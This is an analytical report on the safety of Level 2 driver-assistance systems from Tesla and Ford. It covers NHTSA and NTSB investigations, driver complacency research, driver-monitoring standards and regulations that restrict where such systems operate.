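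Regulators also push manufacturers to reduce false braking. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that slowed down unexpectedly with driver assistance on, a problem owners call phantom braking. The agency had received around 300 complaints, and the investigation came to cover nearly 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars, according to Mint (2026). Any manufacturer could see that making its system brake more readily risked a similar investigation.

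Drivers notice false braking every time it happens, and some of them complain. When a system misses a real obstacle and an attentive driver brakes, the driver may not realize the car failed to respond. Complaints therefore tend to overstate how common false braking is relative to missed obstacles. Some complaints do report missed obstacles, as those about Ford's cruise control show, but NHTSA collected most of the evidence on Ford only after two fatal crashes.

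NHTSA closed the Tesla investigation in July 2026. According to Mint's summary of a Reuters report, the agency did so because the braking generally hadn't made cars leave their lanes or created a significant risk of a rear-end collision, and because complaints had fallen sharply after Tesla updated its software in early 2022. There were 45 complaints in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the closure.

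This suggests that *F*, the harm from false braking, may be lower than manufacturers feared, at least for the kind of slowing these owners reported. It doesn't show that full-force emergency braking would be as harmless in heavy traffic. Ford had also chosen its cutoff years before the result, when the investigation was still open or hadn't begun.

Complaints may have fallen because Tesla made its software better at telling real obstacles from harmless objects, or because it made the software less likely to brake for either. Only a count of missed obstacles before and after the updates would show which. The counts that NHTSA has requested in its visibility investigation start with updates from April 2023, more than a year after the ones that reduced the complaints.

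## How well does a supervising driver protect against a known perception failure?

A carmaker that releases a Level 2 system with a known weakness relies on the driver as a second safeguard. If the software misses a stopped truck, the driver is expected to see it and brake. Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*).

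Two imperfect safeguards can work very well together, but only if they don't tend to fail at the same moments.

### Multiplying the failure rates

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system misses one stopped vehicle in 100, and that a person driving without automation fails to brake for one in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, both happen in one encounter in a million, so the system makes failing to brake for a stopped vehicle 100 times less likely.

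The general rule for the chance that both fail is

*P*(both fail) = *P*(system misses) × *P*(driver fails, given that the system missed).

Using the unaided driver's rate for the last term assumes that people watch the road as closely with the system on as with it off, and that the scenes the software misses are no harder than average for a person. The table shows the effect of relaxing each assumption in turn.

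| Situation (all numbers invented) | System misses | Driver then fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | – | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Driver as attentive as without the system | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Driver less attentive | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Driver less attentive, and dark scenes harder for both | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Driver less attentive, and the system never responds | Always | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

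Suppose that one encounter in ten happens in the dark and that all of the system's misses occur there. Suppose also that drivers using the system fail in one of every 50 dark encounters and one of every 300 others, which still averages one in 200. These drivers have to catch the system's misses only in the dark, where they fail more often than their average suggests.

An automated system supervised by a less attentive driver is still twice as safe as an unaided driver, but it is only half as safe as an unaided driver when the system and the supervising driver share a weakness.

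The last row is closest to a known perception failure. Above its cutoff speed, Ford's cruise control never responded to a stationary vehicle, so, emergency braking aside, it could only make the driver less attentive. A system can therefore reduce crashes overall and still increase them in a condition its maker knew about.

Better software may not solve this, because drivers who see fewer mistakes may fail to catch more of those that remain. If the system's misses fall from one encounter in 100 to one in 1,000, but drivers go from failing to catch one miss in 200 to one in 20, the system and the driver still both fail in one encounter in 20,000.

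### What drivers do when the system works well

Researchers have measured some of this loss of attention on real roads. In Mueller and others' 2025 study of reminders to keep hands on the wheel, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They learned to respond to the first reminder before it escalated, but doing so didn't require them to keep watching the road afterward.

NTSB cites several studies, including another from 2025 by Reagan and others, for the finding that drivers handle phones and built-in screens more with a Level 2 system on than when driving manually. A 2021 study by Reagan's team followed 20 volunteers for a month. Those with Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the month as at the start.

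Morando and others (2021) examined 290 times that Tesla drivers switched Autopilot off on a highway. The drivers looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on than after they took over. With it on, 22 percent of their glances down or toward the center screen lasted more than two seconds, the maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices recommend for a single glance.

These are small groups of volunteers who knew cameras were recording them. Drivers may also switch the system on because they want to look at a phone, so some of the difference could reflect when people choose to use automation.

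Laboratory experiments avoid that problem by assigning people to conditions. In a 1993 experiment that NTSB also cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do two flight-simulator tasks by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the automation missed. They caught about 33 percent of them when the automation's reliability stayed constant and about 82 percent when it kept changing. In a second experiment, volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they detected the missed faults very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

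Psychologists call this loss of vigilance automation complacency. The second experiment suggests that people can supervise a steady system if they have no other task, at least for one laboratory session. A driver who is also following directions on a screen, as in San Antonio, does have another task. The laboratory automation also failed far more often than a car's does, so drivers get much less practice at catching failures.

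Looking at the road may not be enough either. In a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues, led by a researcher at Volvo Cars, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes. The car then failed to respond to an object in its lane, either a stationary car or a large garbage bag. Twenty-one drivers hit the object even though they had their eyes on it, and a driver-facing camera would have rated them attentive. The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected the car to deal with the object.

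Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from automated driving, and longer if they were holding a device. At 75 mph, a car travels about 300 feet in that time and needs another 200 feet to stop. But most of these studies measured the time from the car's takeover request, and a car doesn't issue one for an obstacle it hasn't detected.

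### What NHTSA found in 956 Autopilot crashes

NHTSA's investigation EA22002 is the largest public review of crashes in which both the driving system and the supervising driver failed. It grew out of an inquiry the agency opened in August 2021 into Teslas hitting emergency vehicles. When it closed on April 25, 2024, investigators had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on.

NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), excludes 489 of the 956 crashes because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. Of the other 467, 211 were frontal crashes into a vehicle, person or obstacle in the Tesla's path. In 145 the car lost grip on a slippery road, and in 111 the driver had switched off Autopilot's steering, apparently by accident. Perception failure therefore explains at most some of the 467 crashes, though all 13 fatal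 ones were frontal.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the frontal crashes.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

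At 70 mph, a driver who first sees a stopped vehicle five seconds away has about three seconds to react and still stop short of it. With two seconds, the driver has almost no time to react and can only slow down or swerve. In its closing summary, NHTSA said that an attentive driver would have had enough time to avoid each of the 211 frontal crashes or make it less severe. In nearly half of the crashes where NHTSA measured how long the hazard was visible, it was visible for less than five seconds, so some of those drivers may only have been able to make the crash less severe.

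Investigators could also tell what the driver did in 135 crashes. In 82 percent of them, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78 percent the driver didn't steer or steered less than a second before impact. These figures cover only drivers who crashed, so the 82 percent can't serve as the driver's failure rate in the calculation above.

One of the fatal crashes happened in July 2023, when a 2023 Model Y traveling at highway speed on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA's inspectors concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. Seven years after the Williston crash, Tesla was still relying on the driver to deal with a condition that had already led to deaths in its cars.

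NHTSA also found that the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's attention requirements at the time, according to the car's checks.

### The "critical safety gap"

NHTSA's closing summary described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected Autopilot to handle and what it could handle. NHTSA attributed the gap to a mismatch between a weak system for keeping drivers engaged and a driving system that owners could use widely and easily. It wrote that the gap had led to foreseeable misuse, which had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

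So the agency was objecting to more than what the cameras missed. If drivers know that a system's detection is poor and keep watching, it can be safe enough, but even a system with fairly good detection can be dangerous if its behavior convinces drivers that they don't need to watch.

NHTSA based this partly on comparisons with other makers' Level 2 cars. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to steer, and it switched Autosteer off if they steered harder. Other systems let the driver steer and then resumed. A driver who wanted to keep Autopilot on therefore had a reason not to steer. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" led drivers to trust the system too much, and it called Tesla an "industry outlier".

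The comparison concerns design, and NHTSA had no reliable crash rates to compare. Tesla received automatic data mostly on crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. Most other makers relied on customers to report crashes. NHTSA acknowledged these gaps and said it had examined the circumstances of crashes as well as counts. It therefore has good evidence that Autopilot failed to keep drivers' attention, but much weaker evidence that Autopilot crashed more often than its competitors.

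### The recall and the crashes after it

On December 12, 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars. It said that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla didn't agree with the agency's analysis but chose to carry out the recall (Digital Trends, 2026).

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes in Tesla's Autopilot update. Tesla enlarged the attention alerts and moved them higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y. The car began checking drivers more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on and as they approached traffic controls away from highways. Drivers lost Autopilot for a week if the system had to cut them off three or five times, depending on whether the car could use a cabin camera.

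The fifth change dealt with drivers who canceled the steering by accident while cruise control kept the car moving. Owners could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two, and canceling the steering would then cancel cruise control as well. The car would slow noticeably, alerting the driver. But this setting was off by default in recalled cars, and NHTSA's testers found they could change it while driving.

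All five of the recall's changes concerned the driver. Because none improved the car's ability to detect a truck or a stopped vehicle, the recall could reduce frontal crashes only by making drivers more attentive.

On the day NHTSA closed the main investigation, it opened another, RQ24009, into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) for the new case cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal, six involved slippery roads and five involved accidental cancellation, so all three patterns continued after the update.

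Twenty crashes don't show that the update failed. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or 17 to 18 a month. Twenty in about four and a half months is between four and five a month, apparently a large improvement. However, the later count was preliminary and covered only cars that had already received the update, and reports of other crashes may not yet have arrived. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would allow a proper comparison.

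More troublingly, when the cabin camera was obscured, the agency's own testers couldn't identify any difference in when warnings began between cars with and without the update, so an inattentive driver in an updated car would have had no earlier prompt to look up. The test doesn't show how the update performed with a working camera.

In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, safety engineer Philip Koopman took NHTSA's questions as a sign that Tesla had attempted "the least possible remedy". He was a critic interpreting the agency's letter before Tesla had answered it. Tesla sent its first response in July 2024 and asked NHTSA to keep all of it confidential, so NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) contains no public version.

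By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or nearly 99 percent, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). No public finding yet shows whether it worked. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations* listed the query as open in April 2026, two years after it began, and Digital Trends' October 2026 timeline includes its opening but no result. That month, a Tesla hit a patrol car at a closed-off crash scene in Fairfield, California, but so far the only evidence that FSD was on is the driver's account.

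### What the cars can tell about their drivers

Until recently, many Level 2 cars monitored the driver's attention only by the force of their hands on the steering wheel. This shows that a hand is on the wheel, but not where the driver is looking. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find a better way of sensing engagement. In the board's view, all but one have since responded acceptably. In 2020 the board's chairman said publicly that Tesla was the only one that hadn't replied.

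Ford used a better method in hands-free mode, tracking the driver's head and eyes with a camera on the steering column. The system still classified both drivers in the BlueCruise crashes as attentive in the last five seconds before impact.

The problem in San Antonio was Ford's timing rule, which counted a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away and restarted the count after even a brief look at the road. The driver looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds in between. The NTSB thinks those glances at the road were too short for him to recognize the stopped Honda as a hazard, yet each one reset the timer. He looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds in the last 30 seconds before the crash.

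Under this rule, a driver could repeatedly look down for 4.8 seconds and up for 0.3 seconds without getting an alert. That driver would be watching the road 6 percent of the time, and at 75 mph the car would cover more than 500 feet during each look down.

In the Philadelphia crash, the driver-monitoring camera was on the steering column and couldn't see what lay between the wheel and the windshield. NTSB investigators put a test driver in the same model, matched the crash driver's posture and had him look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system recorded that he was looking through the windshield, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The crash driver had also been drinking, and Ford had not designed the camera to detect drowsiness or impairment.

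Stricter rules exist. Euro NCAP's October 2025 protocol sets conditions for top safety ratings that cover both crashes.

| Driver's behavior | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP protocol, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Detected at 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | As little as 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
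| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

The San Antonio driver's 14 to 20 seconds would have exceeded the European limit unless he had looked at the road for two seconds at a stretch during that time. It isn't fair to judge a 2022 car by a 2025 protocol, but the difference shows that Ford's failures weren't inherent in driver cameras. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard. In 2020 NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to write one, and NHTSA later told the board that SAE had shown little interest. In 2026 NTSB recommended that NHTSA require monitors that add up short glances and can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it.

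Tesla now relies mainly on a cabin camera to monitor drivers too. According to its manual, as reported by Digital Trends, the monitoring won't activate if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Poor light can also impair the car's view of the road, as can low sun, the usual reason for wearing sunglasses. The same conditions could therefore weaken both hazard detection and driver monitoring, as in the calculation's dark scenes.

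### What the makers can say in reply

The makers warned drivers, and the law usually holds drivers responsible for watching the road. The NHTSA figures also support the makers, since an attentive driver had at least a few seconds to act in most of the crashes the agency timed. Complaints about Ford's systems suggest that many owners brake in time.

But a driver's legal responsibility doesn't determine how often that driver will look up in time. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned most of the blame for a 2019 Autopilot crash to the driver, but it also found that the design contributed and held Tesla 33 percent responsible. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The safety argument needs a measured rate of driver failure with the system on, in the scenes it handles badly, and the makers' warnings don't provide one.

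The makers' claim that some designs hold attention better than others has more support. NTSB called Ford's combination of a gaze camera and steering checks an improvement on steering checks alone, though it criticized how Ford had set it up. NHTSA's comparison found that some systems let drivers share the steering, which gives them a reason to keep their hands on the wheel. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards on 14 partial-automation systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. These judgments about design are backed by tests of what a monitor can detect, but there is still no evidence that better-rated systems have fewer crashes.

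A manufacturer that knows where its system is weak could also require drivers to pay more attention there. NTSB noted that Ford's system didn't tighten its attention alerts in the Philadelphia work zone. To address the similar problem of stopped vehicles, Ford's software could have let drivers look away for five seconds below the cruise control's cutoff and only two seconds above it.

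## Why could the systems be used outside the conditions they were designed for?

A carmaker that knows where its system is weak can prevent drivers from using it there. Tesla had not done so before either of the fatal trailer crashes in Florida. It told owners not to use Autosteer on roads with cross traffic, but they could activate it on any road with adequate lane markings. US rules allowed this and still do.

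### Three ways to enforce a limit

The cheapest way to keep a system within its ODD is to tell the driver its limits, which needs no extra equipment and can cover any condition the manufacturer can describe. But this works only if the driver follows the instructions, and even a driver who reads the manual may misunderstand it. In one passage that NTSB quoted in its Delray Beach report, Tesla reserved Autosteer for "highways and limited-access roads". The crash happened on US Highway 441, which is called a highway but has driveways and cross streets.

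A manufacturer can instead store a map of suitable roads in the car and block activation everywhere else, which engineers call geofencing. The software has to work out which road the car is on, which can be hard where a service road runs beside a freeway, and someone has to keep the map current. Maps work well for features that stay in place, such as intersections, sharp curves and narrow lanes. They also cover road beyond the range of the sensors. If a freeway ends in a mile, a car traveling at 70 mph can warn its driver 51 seconds ahead. But the map won't show a car that broke down a minute ago or the sun coming out from behind a cloud.

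The car can also check conditions as it drives, and warn the driver and stop assisting when one passes a threshold. This requires a sensor that can measure the condition and a threshold that leaves the driver time to take over. Speed is easy because every car measures it, but fog and glare are much harder to detect, and Tesla's degradation detector missed such conditions before some crashes.

Run-time checks do little to prevent a crash into a stopped vehicle. The car can brake if its sensors detect the vehicle, but if they miss it, the software has no sign that anything is wrong.

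| Triggering condition | Telling the driver | Blocking by map | Checking at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck crossing at an intersection | Only if the driver complies | Yes, if the map is right | Unreliable, and often too late |
| Vehicle stopped in the lane | No, because nobody knows where it will be | No | Only if the sensors detect it |
| Low sun | Partly | Partly, since a map and a clock give the sun's angle but not the clouds | Only if the car notices the glare |
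| Fog or dust | Partly | No | Only if the car notices in time |
| Work zone | Partly | Only if someone updates the map | If the camera reads the signs or cones |
| Speed too high for the sensors | Only if the driver complies | Partly, through stored speed limits | Yes |

A speed cap reduces the distance at which a car has to recognize a stopped vehicle, although it doesn't prevent the car from encountering one. Because stopped vehicles can appear on any road, this makes a speed cap the most useful enforced limit against them.

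### The 2017 recommendation and the replies

After investigating the Williston crash, NTSB concluded that drivers would continue to misuse these systems unless the systems automatically limited their use to suitable conditions. In 2017 it recommended that six makers of Level 2 cars (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla) add safeguards that impose this limit.

Five of the automakers replied with descriptions of the steps they were taking, and NTSB rated the replies acceptable. Its Delray Beach report doesn't describe each company's steps, and in January 2020 the recommendation was still open for all of them. The ratings show that NTSB was satisfied with the five companies' plans, but they don't prove that any company had blocked its system on unsuitable roads.

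Tesla never officially replied to NTSB. It sent a diagram of its new timings for hands-off warnings, but these timings don't limit where the system can operate.

NTSB also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had such safeguards. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to develop a specific method but would use its authority if it found a defect trend or an incident in which a system hadn't performed as designed. This approach could miss a crash on a road with cross traffic, where Autopilot may perform as Tesla designed it, and a trend becomes visible only after several crashes. NTSB classified the reply as unacceptable in August 2018.

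The Delray Beach crash happened less than seven months later. NTSB counted 34 intersecting roads and private driveways along a five-mile stretch of US 441 around the crash site, or about one every 780 feet. At 69 mph, a car passes one every seven or eight seconds on average, so it would pass about three before Autopilot first warned a driver whose hands were off the wheel. Security officers at the farm the truck was leaving estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles used its entrance each day.

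Any map with road types would have shown that this road was unsuitable. NTSB wrote that Level 2 systems of the time could determine the type of road they were on and whether it fell within their ODD. It also listed road type among the factors that affected when Autopilot warned a driver whose hands were off the wheel. Tesla's software apparently already had the information needed to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, but used it only to time warnings.

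In its Mountain View report of February 2020, NTSB changed the status of its recommendation to Tesla from awaiting a response to unacceptable. It also wrote that the Delray Beach crash might have been prevented if NHTSA had acted after Williston. That is possible but far from certain, because NHTSA would have had to develop a method, find Tesla's cars lacking and get the software changed in about a year and a half.

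A block by road type would not have prevented the Mountain View crash, which happened on a major highway. Autopilot steered the car into the paved wedge between the through lanes and an exit ramp. The lane markings were faded, and the software briefly lost its prediction of the lane lines as the car moved left. A run-time check could have used that loss to alert the driver, but Autopilot gave no alert. Even an immediate alert would have left less than six seconds before impact.

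### Tesla's case for leaving the choice to the driver

Tesla did address the substance of the recommendation during the Mountain View investigation. It told NTSB that ODD limits don't apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It also said drivers could safely use Autopilot on divided and undivided roads if they stayed attentive and ready to take control.

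There is a reasonable argument for letting drivers use a Level 2 system outside the conditions it was designed for. The driver is supposed to watch the road at all times, so the system is never meant to operate unsupervised on any road. The driver can also see things no map contains, such as a flooded lane or a crowd leaving a stadium. If a map error makes the system switch off unexpectedly, that creates a hazard of its own. An attentive driver might also benefit from lane-keeping on a country road, where drifting out of the lane can mean hitting an oncoming car.

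NTSB replied that Tesla was relying on drivers to always be attentive and to know enough to judge where the system would work. It considered both assumptions unrealistic and wrote that, because the misuse was foreseeable, Tesla had created "a system designed to fail". It also disputed Tesla's reading of the SAE levels, which Tesla had cited in support, because it understood SAE to treat the ODD of a Level 2 system as limited.

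SAE's document doesn't require anyone to enforce a limit, so the dispute over its wording matters less than the argument about drivers' attention. If drivers always watched the road, an enforced limit would add almost nothing, because they would brake for the crossing truck themselves. The limit is there for when they aren't watching, and evidence from Autopilot crashes suggests this happens often enough to plan for.

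Tesla's position also conflicts with its own manual, which tells drivers not to use the system on undivided roads. If Tesla considers the system safe there with an attentive driver, it has no obvious reason to give attentive drivers that instruction. Tesla may have included it out of legal caution, but NTSB treated it as a statement of what Tesla had designed the system to do.

Tesla's argument is strongest for conditions that neither a map nor a sensor can identify reliably, because the driver may then be the only safeguard. It is weakest for intersections, which a map can identify because their locations are fixed, but Tesla left Autopilot available on roads with intersections even after the December 2023 recall.

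### Ford's mapped highways

Ford's hands-free BlueCruise works only on what the company calls Blue Zones, which are limited-access highways with detailed maps, lanes within a set range of widths and no overly tight curves. NTSB praised this restriction in its 2026 report because it doesn't depend on the driver's compliance.

Both fatal crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, happened on mapped interstates, as the restriction required. A truck is very unlikely to pull across an interstate, but the cars hit stopped vehicles, which a map can't rule out. Both cars were travelling faster than their cruise control's cutoff.

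Ford's limits on speed were much looser. The Mach-E has an optional mode, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit. Drivers could set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, and they could use BlueCruise without it.

In Philadelphia the car was doing about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Even at its largest tolerance, 20 mph over the detected limit, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control would have held the car to 65 mph, so NTSB inferred that the driver hadn't switched it on. This is likely but not certain, because the car records neither the setting nor the limit it detects. NTSB assumed that the camera had read the work-zone signs, which were clearly visible and would have overridden the map. If the camera missed them, the car would have used the map's normal limit of 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph.

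At 65 mph, the Ford would have needed about four-fifths of the stopping distance it needed at 72 mph. At 45 mph, it would have needed about two-fifths, and its cruise control could have responded to a stationary vehicle if the sensors had detected one with enough confidence.

The work zone didn't restrict BlueCruise either. Closed or narrowed lanes usually switch off the hands-free mode, but the narrowed lanes in Philadelphia were still wide enough for it. A lower speed limit has no effect unless Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control is on.

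Drivers can also get around the location limit by using BlueCruise's second mode, which Ford did not restrict by road type and which works at up to 113 mph. This mode requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, which provides some protection. If a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, the car switches to the hands-on mode and keeps assisting. NTSB said the hands-on mode wasn't a factor in the two crashes, though it could allow drivers to use the system in unsuitable conditions.

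Ford's approach would probably have kept a hands-free system off the road at Delray Beach. To reduce the risk from stopped vehicles, Ford would also have had to lower the system's top speed or improve its detection of stationary objects.

### What the rules require now

No US federal rule requires a Level 2 system to stay within its ODD. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* (2026) notes that nobody in the country approves driver-assistance software before release, so NHTSA can act only afterwards.

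Outsiders often can't tell whether a crash happened inside the system's operational design domain (ODD). *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Model 3s that stopped in freeway lanes in October 2025 and were hit from behind, killing both drivers. Tesla's reports to NHTSA listed driver assistance as engaged, but Tesla had redacted the operating area, the narrative and the software version as confidential business information.

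The European Union and many countries outside it approve vehicles under shared United Nations rules, a system the United States has not joined. One of these rules, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), took effect in September 2024. It covers Level 2 systems and requires the car to act on their limits.

A manufacturer must describe the system's boundaries to the approval authority and identify which of them the car can detect. When the system detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a controllable way. If it detects a boundary ahead, it must inform the driver in good time. If the car can't detect a boundary, the manufacturer must convince the authority that this doesn't make the system unsafe. The manufacturer must also guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse.

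This is close to what NTSB had asked for in 2017. The regulation also counters part of Tesla's argument, because it states that the driver remains responsible at all times and still requires the car to respond to its limits. It defines a highway more clearly than Tesla's manual does, requiring a physical barrier between directions and a ban on pedestrians and cyclists. US 441 wouldn't qualify because it had bicycle lanes on both sides.

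The rules on speed are stricter than Ford's settings. The system may not assist above the country's maximum speed limit, and the manufacturer may not let drivers set a default offset above the posted limit. When the detected limit drops below the speed the system is holding, the system must lower its maximum accordingly, though the manufacturer may let the driver reject the change.

The regulation has weaknesses. It only requires a system to "aim to" detect its boundaries, a phrase UNECE uses for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. It also lets manufacturers define those boundaries. If a manufacturer declared intersections to be within its system's boundaries, the authority would have to judge from documents and tests whether the system could handle them. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists an April 2026 proposal to amend the paragraphs on boundaries.

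Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly authorities apply the regulation. Popa reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's FSD under it in April 2026, after 18 months of testing, but kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request. TechCentral.ie reports that drivers in Europe could set the system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50 percent, until Tesla agreed with Germany to cap the excess at 10 percent. The Dutch review might explain how the authority reconciled that setting with the ban on default offsets.

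A committee of EU member states is due to discuss Tesla's driver-assistance system on December 15, 2026, and may vote on it. If the EU rejects the system, the national approvals already granted would become invalid, according to ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026), which cites Reuters. European regulators can therefore withdraw a system without first proving a defect.

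China's mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. In 2026, 70 percent of new passenger cars in China have such systems, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*.

The standard sets separate requirements for systems that work in a single lane, work across several lanes or follow a navigation route. It also covers data recording, instructions and user training, as Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) reports. These categories let regulators set stricter requirements for a car that follows a navigation route than for one that only holds its lane. Whether the standard keeps either car off unsuitable roads will depend on how the detailed requirements treat operating limits and how strictly the authorities test them.

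### What NTSB's 2026 recommendations would change

In letters dated April 14, 2026, NTSB (2026) asked the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for makers of Level 2 systems. The guidelines would cover maximum operating speeds "based on overall system capabilities" and the use of automatic emergency braking, speed control and driver monitoring alongside the system. They would also cover designs that keep drivers engaged and reduce misuse.

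A maker that followed such guidelines would find the highest speed at which its car could respond to likely hazards, and would set the top speed accordingly. A top speed of 113 mph would be hard to justify that way. But guidelines aren't binding, and companies whose systems most need limits may be the most likely to ignore them.

NTSB also asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring. It sought rules requiring new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer automatically of crashes that the manufacturer must report, and to record more about the system, including whether it was available and when it blocked a driver's attempt to switch it on. Investigators could use the records of blocked attempts to check whether a limit works in practice. NTSB's list doesn't name speed control, the setting it had to infer in Philadelphia, but NHTSA could add it under "any other systems deemed necessary".

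None of the new recommendations repeats the 2017 request that NHTSA verify manufacturers' safeguards. If the government adopted all the new recommendations, American drivers would be monitored more closely and investigators would get better data, but a manufacturer could still legally sell a car with a Level 2 system that drivers can turn on where the owner's manual says not to use it.

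## What made developers reluctant to restrict deployment?

No American rule required Tesla or Ford to block a driver-assistance system where it performed poorly, so any limit was a business decision. A restriction has immediate drawbacks for the company, while the crash it is meant to prevent might never happen. Public documents show several of these drawbacks clearly. They rarely show anyone at a company weighing them against safety, so most claims about motive are inferences.

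### Selling a system that works anywhere

Tesla has a financial incentive not to restrict FSD. It advertised the system at $99 a month, or $1,188 a year, in one of the posts that NHTSA questioned in July 2026. If a million owners subscribed, the company would lose about $12 million a year for every 1 percent who canceled because FSD no longer worked in fog or on their usual route. Elon Musk also has a personal stake, because the pay award that shareholders approved in November 2025 includes a goal of 10 million active FSD subscriptions. These facts don't show that Tesla ever rejected a restriction to protect revenue.

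A restriction would also contradict Tesla's advertising. In its letter, NHTSA quotes 15 public statements and asks whether each one matches what the system was designed to do and has done in practice, whether it implies more automation than the car has, and whether Tesla plans to revise it.

| Statement | By | What NHTSA was investigating or asking |
|---|---|---|
| "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" | Musk | Whether FSD notices when glare, fog or dust degrades its cameras |
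| "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" | Tesla | Which reduced-visibility conditions FSD can't recognize |
| FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions" | Tesla | How far FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare |
| FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter" | Tesla | Nine crashes in reduced visibility |
| "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", to a driver asking about texting | Musk | What drivers may do with FSD on, and how it affects their reactions |

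Musk made his claim about all conditions in reply to a post that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The timestamp encoded in the reply's web address shows that he posted it in June 2025, eight months after NHTSA opened its visibility investigation. Tesla made its claim that FSD isn't limited to specific conditions on March 29, 2026, eleven days after the agency upgraded that investigation.

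Tesla can defend the posts. Several include the word "Supervised", and a website footnote tells buyers that the driver must actively supervise. A car can also "operate" in fog without seeing well. NHTSA has asked about the statements but has not found them false. But if Tesla made FSD switch itself off in dense fog, customers could cite these posts against it.

Tesla has also used FSD's lack of limits to distinguish itself from competitors. In an August 2025 post, it said that FSD works anywhere it's available, "not just on one highway at noon in July". A buyer who accepts that claim will see a system confined to mapped highways, like Ford's hands-free mode, as inferior, even though the map makes it safer.

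### Data and the fear of admitting a defect

Developers improve their software with recordings from cars on the road, so restricting deployment can slow development. Musk has acknowledged that Tesla's customers supply data for improving Autopilot, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The order is a pretrial ruling in Benavides v. Tesla, a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash. The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla knew of Autopilot's problems and put off fixing them until 2023 so that it could collect more data from its cars and eventually earn more.

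Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted recklessly "for the sake of developing their product and maximizing profit". She had to view the evidence in the plaintiffs' favor at that stage, so her ruling isn't a finding about Tesla's motive.

Developers also lose less data than it might seem by restricting a Level 2 system, because the car's cameras can still record while a person drives. If Tesla had blocked Autosteer on country roads, it would have lost only recordings of how Autosteer behaves there and when drivers correct it. Those corrections help engineers find errors. A driverless taxi company loses much more when it keeps its cars out of an area, because they collect neither data nor fares there.

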